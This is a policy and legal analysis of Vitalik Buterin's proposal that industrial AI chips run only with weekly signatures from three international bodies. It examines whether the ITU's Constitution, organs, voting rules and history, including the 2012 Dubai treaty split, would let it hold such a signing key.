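# The International Telecommunication Union as a signer of global AI chip authorizations

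## The proposed weekly chip signature and the ITU in outline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Through it, governments share out radio frequencies and satellite orbits, agree on technical standards for networks, and help poorer countries build them. It has no say today over whether a computer chip may run. This report examines a proposal to give international bodies such a say, made by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. In the essay *d/acc* (5 January 2025), he suggested that industrial AI hardware should keep running only if three major international bodies sign an authorization for it every week.

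He did not say which bodies he had in mind, and a web search found no later writer who names the ITU for the role, so its candidacy is hypothetical.

### Buterin's proposal

D/acc stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin generally thinks people should speed up technologies that help with defence, such as vaccines and computer security, without giving more power to a central authority. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that this was too slow. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin made the chip proposal in his reply, in which he asks what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time short.

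Buterin's first choice is liability, meaning rules that let people sue over the harm an AI system causes. He would aim these rules mainly at users, and also at the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He would extend them to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks on the way to a catastrophe, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. He would support the hardware scheme only if he became convinced that the world needs something more "muscular" than liability. Its purpose would be a soft pause, a cut of about 90 to 99 percent in the world's available compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

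The scheme would work as follows.

1. Manufacturers fit a trusted chip, a small security component, to the industrial-scale AI hardware they produce. Consumer devices such as laptops go without it.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign an authorization. At least one of the three must have no military affiliation.
3. Operators fetch the signatures over the Internet and the trusted chip checks them. With all three in hand, the hardware runs for another week.
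4. If a signature is missing, the hardware stops when the old authorization runs out, and it stays off until a complete new one appears.

A digital signature is a string of numbers that proves who approved a message. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. Software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Changing even one letter of the message makes the check fail, and nobody knows a practical way to derive the private key from a well-made public key. In the weekly scheme, each trusted chip would need to store three public keys and no private ones, so prying one open would teach a thief nothing about how to sign. Replacing the stored public keys or cutting the check out of the circuit would be a better attack.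 The cryptography is old and dependable, so the main difficulty is physically protecting the stored keys and the circuit that checks signatures.

Buterin wants the signatures to be "device-independent". The signed message would authorize industrial AI hardware to run that week, with no serial number, owner or country attached. Any copy would work on every device, so the signers would have no practical way to switch off one company's chips and spare another's. They might still try to pass the signatures privately to a favoured government. *d/acc* includes an optional measure that would make this harder. The trusted chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof (a way to prove a statement without revealing anything else) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger anyone can read.

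This all-or-nothing property is Buterin's main reason for preferring hardware to a shutdown order backed only by law. He considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military. A technical rule that applies to every machine alike makes such exemptions harder, but a state with its own chip factories could still build machines for its army without the trusted chip. The essay's only check on this is random inspection.

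He also argues that the ability to pause would burden developers little until a crisis comes, and that a limit on hardware should stay useful longer than a limit on some feature of today's models. California's SB-1047 bill, for instance, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He expects the nuisance of going online every week to create pressure against extending the scheme to people's own computers.

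Buterin does not present any of this as a lasting solution. He writes that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. According to Coinlive, when one reader called the plan naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that it was "a daunting task" but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult to some extent.

### What three of three means for a signer

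A scheme with several signers needs a rule for how many must sign. If there are *n* signers and the hardware needs *k* signatures, then any *k* signers can keep it running, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it by withholding their signatures. Under a two-of-three rule, it takes two signers to do either. Buterin's three-of-three rule requires every signer to sign, so any one of them can stop the hardware by refusing.

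A body that holds one of the keys therefore has almost no power except to refuse. Even if it is corrupt or captured, it cannot keep the chips running when either of the other two keyholders objects. But it can stop them alone, for good reasons or for bad ones, such as extracting money or a political concession. It can also stop them unintentionally, because a strike, fire or budget dispute that prevents the signature has the same effect on the data centres as a vote to pause.

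If a signer loses its private key and has no copy, the chips stop until somebody repairs the arrangement. If a thief copies the key, the chips keep running, and the thief cannot authorize them alone because two other signatures are still needed. But the signer loses its veto, because the thief can publish a signature that the signer withholds. Spare copies of the key protect against loss, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

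The rule makes it easy to begin a pause but doesn't provide a way to sustain one. Stopping the chips for one to two years would require about 52 to 104 consecutive weeks without a complete authorization. If only one of the three bodies wanted the pause, it would have to refuse to sign every week, despite any pressure from the owners of the idle machines and their governments.

### The hardware in late 2026

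As of early December 2026, no country appears to require AI chips to stop working without an outside signature, and Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, rejects the idea. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) have no kill switches and should not have them. It argues that such controls create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip meant to preserve the US government's access to private communications. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it.

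Part of this argument does not apply to Buterin's design. Nvidia most strongly criticizes secret backdoors, whereas the weekly authorization would be public and would give the signers no access to anyone's data. The objection to single points of failure does apply, because the design has three signers and losing any one of them would halt all the chips.

Engineers have studied such mechanisms as "offline licensing", in which a chip needs cryptographic permission from a regulator to operate. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a survey from about the beginning of 2026, distinguishes three grades of protection. A firmware update (a change to the built-in software of existing chips) could be ready within months but would offer only weak security. Tamper-evident hardware would show an inspector whether someone had interfered with it. For tamper-proof hardware, which would have to withstand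 a determined state, the survey relies on a January 2024 forecast by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that development would take four to eight years.

Progress since then has been slight. The best-known effort, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a protective enclosure. It received about $4 million and demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but the survey found no active flexHEG projects a little over a year later. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* considers wide deployment feasible, given enough money and the cooperation of chip makers, around 2029 to 2033 for tamper-evident parts added to existing machines and around 2032 to 2037 for tamper-proof parts. It stresses that these dates are possible rather than likely. Buterin counts on random inspection, so tamper-evident parts might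 be enough, provided that rival states let inspectors into their data centres. Either kind would require refitting or replacing chips already in use.

Chip tracking does exist. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which proves where each GPU is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records feed audits by the US Commerce Department. It cannot switch anything off. Nvidia describes the program that runs on customers' machines as read-only, and said when the service was still voluntary that it could not change how a GPU operates.

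American legislation is heading the same way. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, to catch smuggling to China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which brought it close to becoming law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose a mechanism and includes periodic site audits among the options. Rehman objects that these audits could be announced in advance, and that owners who know the date can move chips out of sight. The same weakness would undo the inspections Buterin relies on.

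Supporters of the act take care to deny that it leads to remote shutdown, noting in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out reading it as a requirement for a kill switch. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, resisted even tracking, calling the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later recalled that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is some reason to discount the industry's claims of impossibility, but it is weaker evidence that authorization is feasible, because authorization needs a component that can halt the machine and that its owner cannot remove.

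### The ITU and its organs

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists who should issue the licences as an open problem. The ITU has some obvious advantages for the role. It is a civilian body, so it might serve as the signer without military ties in Buterin's proposal. Nearly every state belongs to it, and it has spent a century and a half on technical systems that require governments to cooperate.

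Twenty European states founded the ITU in Paris on 17 May 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, so that telegrams could cross borders under common rules. It took its present name in 1932, when it merged with the body that dealt with radio. In 1949 it became a specialized agency of the United Nations, which means it is part of the UN system but has its own treaty, members and budget. It is based in Geneva and has 194 Member States, each with one vote. About 900 companies, universities and other organizations also take part in its work.

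The ITU divides its work among three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector deals with frequencies and satellite orbits, the Standardization Sector with technical standards for networks, and the Development Sector with access in poorer countries. The standards are called ITU Recommendations, and they are voluntary unless a state writes them into its law. Two other instruments bind the states that accept them: the Radio Regulations, on the use of frequencies and orbits, and the International Telecommunication Regulations, on telecommunication services between countries.

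The ITU's highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, where all Member States meet every four years to elect the leadership and can amend the ITU's Constitution. A Council of 48 Member States governs between conferences. The Secretary-General, elected for four years, runs the staff and is the organization's legal representative.

Two smaller organs do the work that comes closest to operating a technical system. The Radiocommunication Bureau, a permanent staff, examines the frequency plans that governments submit and records them in the Master International Frequency Register, which gives them international recognition. The government that files the plan for a satellite network, called the notifying administration, is also responsible for it afterwards. The Radio Regulations Board decides disputed cases. Its twelve members work part-time, and the conference elects them as individuals rather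 than as delegates of their governments.

"The ITU signs" could therefore mean a vote of 48 governments, a ruling by twelve part-time experts or a routine act by a staff office in Geneva. All three would produce the same signature, but they would fail in different ways and be open to different kinds of pressure.

### What to ask of a signer

Buterin explicitly requires only that the bodies be international and major, and that one of them have no military affiliation. The way the scheme works implies considerably more requirements for any candidate, including the ITU.

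The first legal question is whether a body's founding treaty lets it hold a key and withhold a signature, or whether its members would have to change the treaty. The body also needs independence, because a refusal would idle machines worth vast sums, and the states that own them may also elect its leaders and fund it. Even a body with legal power and independence may be unable to decide in time. Warning signs from an AI system could require a decision within days, and an assembly that meets every four years cannot act that quickly.

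In ordinary times, the signer only has to produce one correct signature every week and keep its key safe from theft and loss. This requires technical competence. Judging whether the evidence of danger from an AI system justifies a pause requires a different kind of competence, which a technically capable organization might lack entirely.

It remains unclear whether the states that have the chips would accept the scheme. American companies design most of the advanced ones, Taiwan manufactures them, and the Netherlands supplies essential machinery, so a few governments could keep a signer's public key out of the hardware. States that buy chips are suspicious too. Shilov's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that location checks could serve as a backdoor for the US government.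 Buterin's answer to such mistrust is to limit everyone equally, which requires signers that the US and Chinese governments would both trust with the power to stop their machines.

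## Whether the ITU's treaty lets it hold a signing key

The ITU's basic treaty is its Constitution, which governments adopted in Geneva in 1992. It took effect on 1 July 1994 and replaced a convention of 1982. A second treaty, the Convention, fills in the details. Lawyers cite the Constitution's provisions by the numbers printed beside them. No provision of the Constitution mentions computers or artificial intelligence. The ITU can certainly own a safe and keep a private key in it, since No. 176 gives it whatever legal capacity its functions require in each member's territory. But using the key to decide whether the world's AI chips run is probably outside the ITU's powers under the present text.

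### Sending signals and running chips

Article 1 lists the ITU's purposes, which include cooperation "for the improvement and rational use of telecommunications of all kinds" (No. 3), help for developing countries with their networks (No. 4), more efficient technical facilities (No. 5) and spreading the benefits of new telecommunication technologies to everyone in the world (No. 6). The vaguest purpose is to promote a "broader approach" to telecommunications in the global information economy and society (No. 9). Even this one is about telecommunications, so whether the ITU's purposes cover holding a signing key depends largely on what that word means.

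The Annex defines telecommunication in No. 1012 as sending or receiving signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, light or other electromagnetic means. "Intelligence" here has its old sense of news or information. The definition covers a very broad range of content and media, but something must be sent or received. Computation changes information rather than carrying it somewhere, and a chip that multiplies numbers to train an AI model is not communicating with anyone in the ordinary sense.

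A lawyer could still argue that the weekly authorization falls under this definition. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over electrical and optical links, so a training run consists partly of signals sent by wire and light. The authorization is also a message that operators fetch over the Internet. No. 17 also directs the ITU to promote measures for "ensuring the safety of life through the cooperation of telecommunication services". If a machine threatened lives, refusing to transmit the authorization that keeps it running could arguably be such a measure.

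The ITU's members have also let its work spread well beyond what the treaty's text names. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the 179 states at the November 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha agreed to promote secure and interoperable AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build AI skills. *ITU moves closer to clamping down on untrammeled growth of LEO satellite constellations* (de Selding) reports that the ITU has concluded it has a legal mandate over orbital debris and collision risk in low Earth orbit. Lawyers interpret a treaty partly through what its parties do under it, so each extension makes the next one easier to defend.

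The debris example offers less support than it seems to, because the ITU's lawyers have some treaty text to rely on for orbits and none for chips. No. 196 describes orbits as limited natural resources that states must use rationally, and no provision describes chips in a similar way. The AI work agreed in Doha consists of standards, advice and training, none of which can stop a machine from running.

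The argument from signals would also bring under the ITU washing machines, which carry signals along their internal wires, and banks, which move money by sending messages. Nobody thinks the ITU regulates either. The Constitution treats other electrical equipment separately from telecommunication installations. In Nos. 189A and 199, the members recognize the need to stop "electrical apparatus and installations of all kinds" from disrupting telecommunications. That phrase covers an AI data centre, so these provisions would apply if its machines gave off radio noise, or perhaps if an AI running on them attacked a network. But they call on states to act, not the ITU, and they cover only harm to telecommunications.

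Another difficulty is that the ITU doesn't license equipment even in its own field, so a weekly authorization would give it a power over computers that it has never had over radio transmitters. SatNews' *The Radio Regulations Treaty* (2026) explains that the ITU coordinates frequencies and orbits, while national regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States issue the operating licences. Articles 34 and 35 reserve to each state the right to cut off communications.

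### The nuclear weapons case

In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, considered how far a specialized agency can go outside its field. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law. The Court declined to answer because the question lay outside the WHO's field.

The ICJ reasoned that, under the "principle of speciality", international organizations have the powers that states gave them rather than the general competence of a state. Those powers are limited by the common interests that the states entrusted to them. The WHO did not need to know whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because it could deal with their health effects either way. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, the WHO's responsibilities are limited to public health and cannot encroach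 on those of other parts of the UN system, and disarmament and the use of force are matters for the UN itself.

Under the same reasoning, the ITU could study what AI does to networks and write standards for data-centre links, but it could not decide which computers may run. Buterin's motive weakens the ITU's case, because he most fears a disaster caused by militaries, and a device to restrain armies looks more like arms control than telecommunications. The two cases differ in that the WHO was asking for a legal opinion, whereas the ITU would be accepting a new job from its members. But the Court based its answer on the nature of specialized agencies, and the ITU is also one.

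### Resolutions and the Radio Regulations Board

The members' easiest option would be to pass a resolution at a Plenipotentiary Conference, which is how they usually change the ITU's policy. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asks the Doha meeting to leave the entire Constitution unchanged, on the grounds that revising resolutions is a more efficient way to change direction. The African Telecommunication Union's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) also asks for no change, for the sake of legal stability. The ITU already has a resolution on AI, No. 214. The list of conference documents in the ITU's *Contributions* (2026) includes competing proposals to revise it, one from Australia and another from China, India and Viet Nam.

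A resolution needs no ratification, and No. 69 requires the Council to perform any duties the conference assigns to it, so procedurally the conference could tell the Council to hold a key. But No. 49 allows the conference to set policies for fulfilling the purposes in Article 1, which is different from adding a purpose. The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion* (1996) treats procedure and powers as separate questions, finding that the WHO's assembly had followed the correct procedure but that its request was outside the agency's powers. A resolution also cannot oblige any country to put trusted chips in its hardware, because Nos. 29 to 31 do not include resolutions among the ITU's binding instruments.

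These objections might never matter if every major power voted in favour, since nobody would want to raise them. But if the United States or China voted against, that government would have a respectable legal argument that the ITU had no right to withhold a signature, and would make it during a pause.

The Radio Regulations Board would be an attractive keyholder because its members are supposed to be independent. Under No. 98 they serve as "custodians of an international public trust" and represent neither their states nor their regions. No. 99 forbids them to request or receive instructions from any government, organization or person, and No. 100 bars ITU members from trying to influence them. The Board's size is limited to twelve members or 6 percent of the number of Member States, whichever is greater. With 194 states, 6 percent is 11.64, so the limit is twelve.

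A competent conference can give the Board extra duties. The Council can too, with the consent of a majority of the Member States (currently 98), when it is preparing for such a conference or carrying out its decisions. But No. 97 limits these duties to "the assignment and utilization of frequencies". Nobody can plausibly describe training an AI model that way, so the Board cannot hold the signing key without an amendment.

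It would also be an odd group to ask. No. 93 requires expertise in radio, not AI, and No. 98 requires members to stay out of decisions that directly concern their own administration (the government department that deals with the ITU). That rule makes sense when two countries dispute a satellite filing. But a weekly authorization covers every device in the world at once, so a strict reading could exclude all the members from countries with large data centres, who might know the most about them.

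### Binding regulations

The ITU's Administrative Regulations are two binding sets of rules, the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations, which No. 31 of the Constitution describes as governing "the use of telecommunications". World conferences can revise them without amending the Constitution, but under Nos. 92 and 147 the revisions must conform to it. A revision therefore cannot extend the regulations to computation if the Constitution does not cover it.

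A better draft might regulate the chips' connections instead of the chips, by requiring states to refuse international telecommunication service to any AI data centre whose hardware does not check for the weekly authorization. This is much closer to the ITU's existing work, and it would put commercial pressure on cloud companies, which sell computing to distant customers. It would do little about a military cluster that trains its models offline. It would also be in tension with No. 186, which requires members to keep international telecommunications rapid and uninterrupted, and the ITU would still need authority to issue or withhold the authorization.

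States can decline a revision, too. Article 54 works as follows.

- A revision binds, from the day it takes effect, the states that have already notified their consent (No. 216A).
- A state that signed the revision but has not yet consented applies it provisionally, unless it objected when signing (No. 217D).
- If that state remains silent for 36 months after the revision takes effect, the ITU treats it as having consented (No. 221A).
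- A state that neither signs nor consents keeps its old obligations.

A state that has signed a revision is therefore bound by it if it stays silent, but no state has to sign. Some members signed the 2012 revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations and others did not. States may also accept a revision with reservations that exclude parts of it, and an obvious one would exclude their own military computers. Article 48 already leaves members their "entire freedom" over military radio installations.

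### An arrangement among some states

A smaller group of countries could act without the rest. No. 193 preserves the right of members to make "special arrangements" on telecommunication matters, and No. 76A allows the Secretary-General to be the depositary of these. A depositary keeps the text of an agreement, receives the ratifications and tells the parties about them. This work is clerical, and it would not give the Secretary-General a private key or any power to refuse a signature.

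The arrangement must also be limited to matters "which do not concern Member States in general". A soft pause would affect nearly every country, including those that own no advanced chips but rent them through the cloud. So No. 193 is a poor fit, even if computation counts as a telecommunication matter.

States do not need the ITU's permission to make an ordinary treaty, though. The countries that design, manufacture and buy most AI chips could write one that creates the weekly authorization, then invite the ITU to sign the authorizations. The treaty could in principle include Taiwan, which does not belong to the ITU. Under No. 23, a state outside the UN can join the ITU only if two-thirds of its members approve.

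The ITU has received a similar invitation before. In March 2012 a conference in Berlin adopted the Space Protocol, a treaty meant to help companies borrow money against satellites and other space equipment. The treaty's international registry would need a supervisor, according to the ITU's *Supervisory Authority of the future international registration system for Space Assets*, and the conference asked the ITU to consider taking the role. The ITU Council treated this as a decision for a Plenipotentiary Conference (ITU Council text). It let the Secretary-General express interest without prejudging the decision, and it wanted to weigh the financial, legal and technical implications (ITU paper, 2014). In 2016 it asked what conditions and limits the role would need (ITU document, 2017). The Council then sent a conclusion to the 2018 conference for delegates to decide on (further ITU paper).

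The ITU deliberated for six years over a register of satellites, a subject it knows better than any other body. An invitation to sign authorizations for AI chips would be harder to accept. A separate treaty can bind its own parties and settle who pays, but it cannot expand the ITU's powers, so the ITU's members would still have to decide whether its Constitution allowed it to sign.

### Amending the Constitution

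An amendment would settle the doubt about the ITU's mandate. It could add a purpose to Article 1, define the hardware, name the organ that holds the key and state when that organ may refuse to sign. If the members chose the Radio Regulations Board to hold the key, they could remove the limit in No. 97 at the same time. Drafting the amendment would be easier than finding the votes for it.

Any Member State may propose an amendment, but No. 224 requires the proposal to reach the Secretary-General at least eight months before the conference opens. The Doha conference opened on 9 November 2026, so amendments were due by 9 March, while other proposals had until July or later, according to the ITU's *Documents* page. The next ordinary conference is in 2030, and India has offered to host it, according to *India likely to host ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2030* (2026). If it also opens in November,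 governments will have to submit any chip amendment by March 2030.

Adopting an amendment requires the votes of two-thirds of the accredited delegations that have the right to vote (No. 227). According to the ITU's *PP 26 election process* (2025), a state must be a party to the Constitution and the Convention to vote, its credentials must be in order, and it must not have fallen too far behind with its dues. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members attended at Doha. If all 179 had qualified to vote, an amendment would have needed 120 votes, and 60 states could have blocked it.

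They would not have had to vote against it. The two-thirds is a share of the delegations entitled to vote, not of the votes cast, so an abstention or absence counts the same as a no. Pham, in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*, reports that members cast 173 votes in that election. If 179 delegations had been entitled to vote on an amendment and only 173 had voted, its supporters would still have needed 120 votes, or 69 percent of those cast.

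The total could reach 120 without any country that designs advanced chips or makes the machinery to produce them. Under No. 229, an amendment takes effect on a date set by the conference, and only among the states that have ratified it by then. Others can join later but can't be forced to, so the chip-producing countries could stay out. The conference must also put all its amendments into one package, which states can't ratify in part, so a government that wanted the chip amendment might have to accept an unrelated change it disliked.

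Ratification can be very slow. A large set of amendments that the ITU adopted in Minneapolis on 6 November 1998 entered into force in Britain on 2 August 2017, nearly nineteen years later, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Instruments Amending the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union* (2017). Interest in amendments has since faded. The margin notes in the Constitution mark no change after 2010, and Gibson's account of the decisions in Doha mentions none.

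Members that didn't want to wait for the next ordinary conference could call an extraordinary one with a restricted agenda. Two-thirds of all members, or 130 of 194, must either request it individually or approve a proposal from the Council (Nos. 59C and 59D). Calling the conference could therefore take more states than passing the amendment there. The eight-month rule in No. 224 makes no exception for extraordinary conferences, so even if 130 governments already agreed, it would probably take most of a year to reach the first ratification.

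This is far too slow for a government responding to alarming new evidence about an AI system, but it may be adequate for advance preparation. The hardware may not be in wide use before the early 2030s, so an amendment adopted in 2030 would not necessarily cause a delay.

A missing signature will stop data centres that contain the chip even if their country has not ratified the amendment, and it will have no effect in a country that has ratified but never installed the chip. The treaty therefore needs the chip-making states mainly to build the hardware, and their 2 or 3 votes out of 120 hardly matter.

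### Who may give the keyholder orders

Article 27 protects the ITU's elected officials and staff in much the same way as No. 98 protects the Board. They may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other authority outside the ITU (No. 150), and the members promise not to try to influence them (No. 151). They also may not have a financial interest in a telecommunications business (No. 152). That rule was written with telephone companies in mind and does not clearly cover shares in an AI developer, so the ITU would need a broader rule if it signed chip authorizations.

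The treaty's protections against government influence have some weaknesses. Governments nominate the candidates for the top posts from among their own nationals (No. 62). Under No. 153, a government should not recall a national who has won one of these posts, but only "as far as possible". The ban on instructions also covers only authorities outside the ITU, and the Council is part of the ITU. A minister may not demand a signature from the Secretary-General, but may send a representative to the Council to argue for a decision that requires one. The Council consists of states, and Article 27 does not protect their representatives.

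The protection that the independence clauses offer therefore depends on the choice of organ. If a staff office signed under a fixed rule, the clauses would protect it from a single angry government, but not from a Council majority that changed the rule. If the Council itself decided each week, the clauses would hardly apply.

### Disputes, withdrawal and breach

If the ITU withheld its signature and a government thought this unlawful, Article 56 would give the government no procedure for a dispute with the ITU. The article covers disputes between Member States over the treaty. They can negotiate, use diplomatic channels or agree on some other method (No. 233), and if they do none of these, either side can go to arbitration (No. 234). An optional protocol makes settlement compulsory among the states that have joined it (No. 235). Article 56 also doesn't help a company whose machines are idle,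 and it doesn't provide for an emergency order to restore a signature during a dispute.

A dissatisfied state can leave the ITU by giving notice to the Secretary-General, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later (Nos. 236 and 237). It must give up the Constitution and the Convention together, so if the weekly authorization were part of the Constitution, a state could not escape it and remain in the ITU. Some governments would accept a pause to keep their place in the frequency system. A very powerful one might leave anyway, and the dispute about AI would then damage the coordination of satellites and radio. The notice period is about as long as the shorter version of Buterin's pause. A state that gave notice on the first day would therefore be legally free at about the time that version ended, although its chips would still need three signatures.

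The Constitution sets no penalty for violations, such as fines or expulsion, and provides no inspectors. Under Article 39, members are to inform one another about infringements and help one another deal with them. A state can lose its vote for unpaid dues (No. 169) or for failing to ratify the Constitution after signing it (No. 210), but not for violating it.

This hardly matters for the weekly refusal, because the hardware enforces it, but it matters a great deal for everything that has to happen beforehand, such as fitting the trusted chips, leaving them in place and admitting inspectors. A government that secretly removed the chips from its military data centres would keep its full vote in the ITU as long as it paid its dues.

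## One state, one vote in the Dubai treaty and New IP disputes

Each ITU member state has one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as that of the United States. But members seldom settle policy by voting. They prefer consensus, negotiating until no government objects strongly enough to block the text. At a treaty conference in Dubai in 2012, consensus broke down, the majority won a vote, and 55 delegations did not sign the treaty. Starting in 2019, Huawei and its partners asked the ITU's standards groups to design a successor to the Internet's basic protocol. Too many members objected for the plan to reach consensus, and it stalled.

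### The vote in Dubai

Governments had last revised the International Telecommunication Regulations in Melbourne in 1988, when most international traffic consisted of telephone calls between national monopolies. The regulations mostly covered how these monopolies connected their networks and shared the revenue. By 2012, commercial contracts had replaced much of that system, and the Internet had developed almost entirely outside it. About 150 states sent delegates to Dubai that December for the World Conference on International Telecommunications, which had the power to rewrite the regulations.

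Non-governmental bodies ran the Internet's technical core. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, wrote the main standards. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinated domain names and numerical addresses under a contract with the US government. Supporters call this the multistakeholder model, because companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part. Many governments disliked depending on ICANN because it answered to Washington. During the conference somebody leaked a draft in which Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and several other states proposed equal rights for governments to manage the Internet, including its names and addresses. The sponsors withdrew the proposal within days.

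The text that the conference adopted was much milder. Three parts of it caused most of the trouble over the Internet.

- Article 6, on security, committed states to "endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks.
- Article 7, on spam, asked them to try to prevent "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" and to cooperate in doing so.
- A resolution attached to the treaty, with no binding force, supported an equal role for all governments in international Internet governance.

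The opening article excluded the content of communications from the treaty's scope. Opponents replied that nobody can filter spam without examining messages, and that a government could cite its duty to secure networks to justify monitoring or blocking them. They also disliked the attached resolution because, however weak its wording, it put the Internet on the ITU's agenda at a treaty conference.

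Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's Secretary-General, had promised that the conference would work by consensus and avoid votes. But late on 12 December, the chair asked delegates to raise their nameplates so that he could judge the "temperature of the room" on the Internet resolution. Most of those who responded favoured it, and he treated it as adopted. Some delegates protested that they had not known the nameplates would decide anything.

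The next day the conference did vote. African states wanted the preamble to recognize a right of Member States to use international telecommunication services, a right that mattered to countries under sanctions. The United States and its allies objected to giving governments such a right in a passage about human rights. Iran called for a vote, and the African text passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The US delegation then announced that it would not sign the treaty, and Britain, Canada and others took the same position.

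When the conference closed on 14 December, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign had done so. China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia signed, and so did Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, South Africa and South Korea. The United States, Japan, Australia and nearly all of the European Union refused, along with India, Kenya and the Philippines. The preamble was settled by 77 votes, which came from only 40 percent of the ITU's 193 members at the time. That was enough under the rules, but the result did not oblige any member to sign the treaty.

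### Two versions of one treaty

The revised regulations took effect on 1 January 2015 among the states that had accepted them, while the others kept the 1988 text. Under the general law of treaties, the 1988 text governs dealings between a state that has accepted both versions and one that has accepted only the old one.

The members still disagree about whether having two versions of the regulations is a problem. In the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), some see no practical difficulty, while others regard the split as an embarrassment that makes the regulations work less well. The Council has set up three such expert groups since 2016, which have held a total of sixteen meetings. The members also disagree about whether anybody uses the regulations. One set of members surveyed the operators in its region and found none that did, while another reported that its operators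 cite the regulations in commercial contracts.

The third expert group also disagreed about whether a new version should cover AI, cybersecurity, satellite constellations and data protection. Opponents said a treaty is too inflexible for technologies that change so quickly. One participant, Hill, proposed that states ensure that no AI system has full autonomous control over critical infrastructure in the international network, and that they promise not to require "backdoors" in mass-market technology. A government suspicious of the trusted chip might try to apply such a ban to it, although the chip is not meant for mass-market devices.

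The ITU group listed four options: suspend the discussion, suspend it until consensus appears, convene another expert group, or call a new treaty conference. It reached no consensus on these either. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), an organization of mostly former Soviet states, favours the conference. It told the group that parties that have lost interest in a treaty should not prevent the rest from improving it, since they can remain on the 1988 text.

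RCC (2026) reports that at the group's last meeting, in January, Belarus, Tajikistan and the Russian companies MegaFon and Rostelecom were among those who submitted papers on revising the treaty and calling a conference. The RCC suggested that the host of the ITU's 2028 standards assembly could also invite governments to the treaty conference. Uzbekistan, an RCC member, has offered to host that assembly, according to the ITU's 2026 list of information documents.

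### The regulations and the Internet at Doha

The expert groups work under Resolution 146, in which the Plenipotentiary Conference orders reviews of the regulations. The Doha conference of November 2026 therefore had to decide whether to continue the reviews, end them or start negotiating a new treaty. In April, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa had sent the Council a paper on revising the regulations, according to the ITU's 2026 list of Council papers. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that a group of African states filed an amendment to Resolution 146 on 7 November, two days before the conference opened.

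The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF and the multistakeholder model, campaigned against a new treaty conference. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warns that such a conference could revive the 2012 split and lead to binding rules on matters that technical bodies handle better. The society also opposed giving the ITU a larger role in standards and the domain name system.

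Another argument concerned the ITU Council's working group on Internet policy, in which only governments make decisions. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Malaysia, South Africa and three other states said in a paper for the Council that the group had produced little except summaries and compilations of other people's views. They wanted the group to develop policy. The Internet Society feared that this would move decisions about the Internet into a forum for governments alone.

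Nobody has publicly explained how Doha settled these questions. CircleID reports that delegates had proposals before them on Internet identifiers, domain name security and the economics of connecting networks, but that the ITU's closing announcement does not describe what happened to those proposals or to Resolution 146. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, the official record of the decisions, on 27 November, but only authorized users can read them. Such restrictions would be a problem if the ITU one day had to explain publicly why it had stopped the chips.

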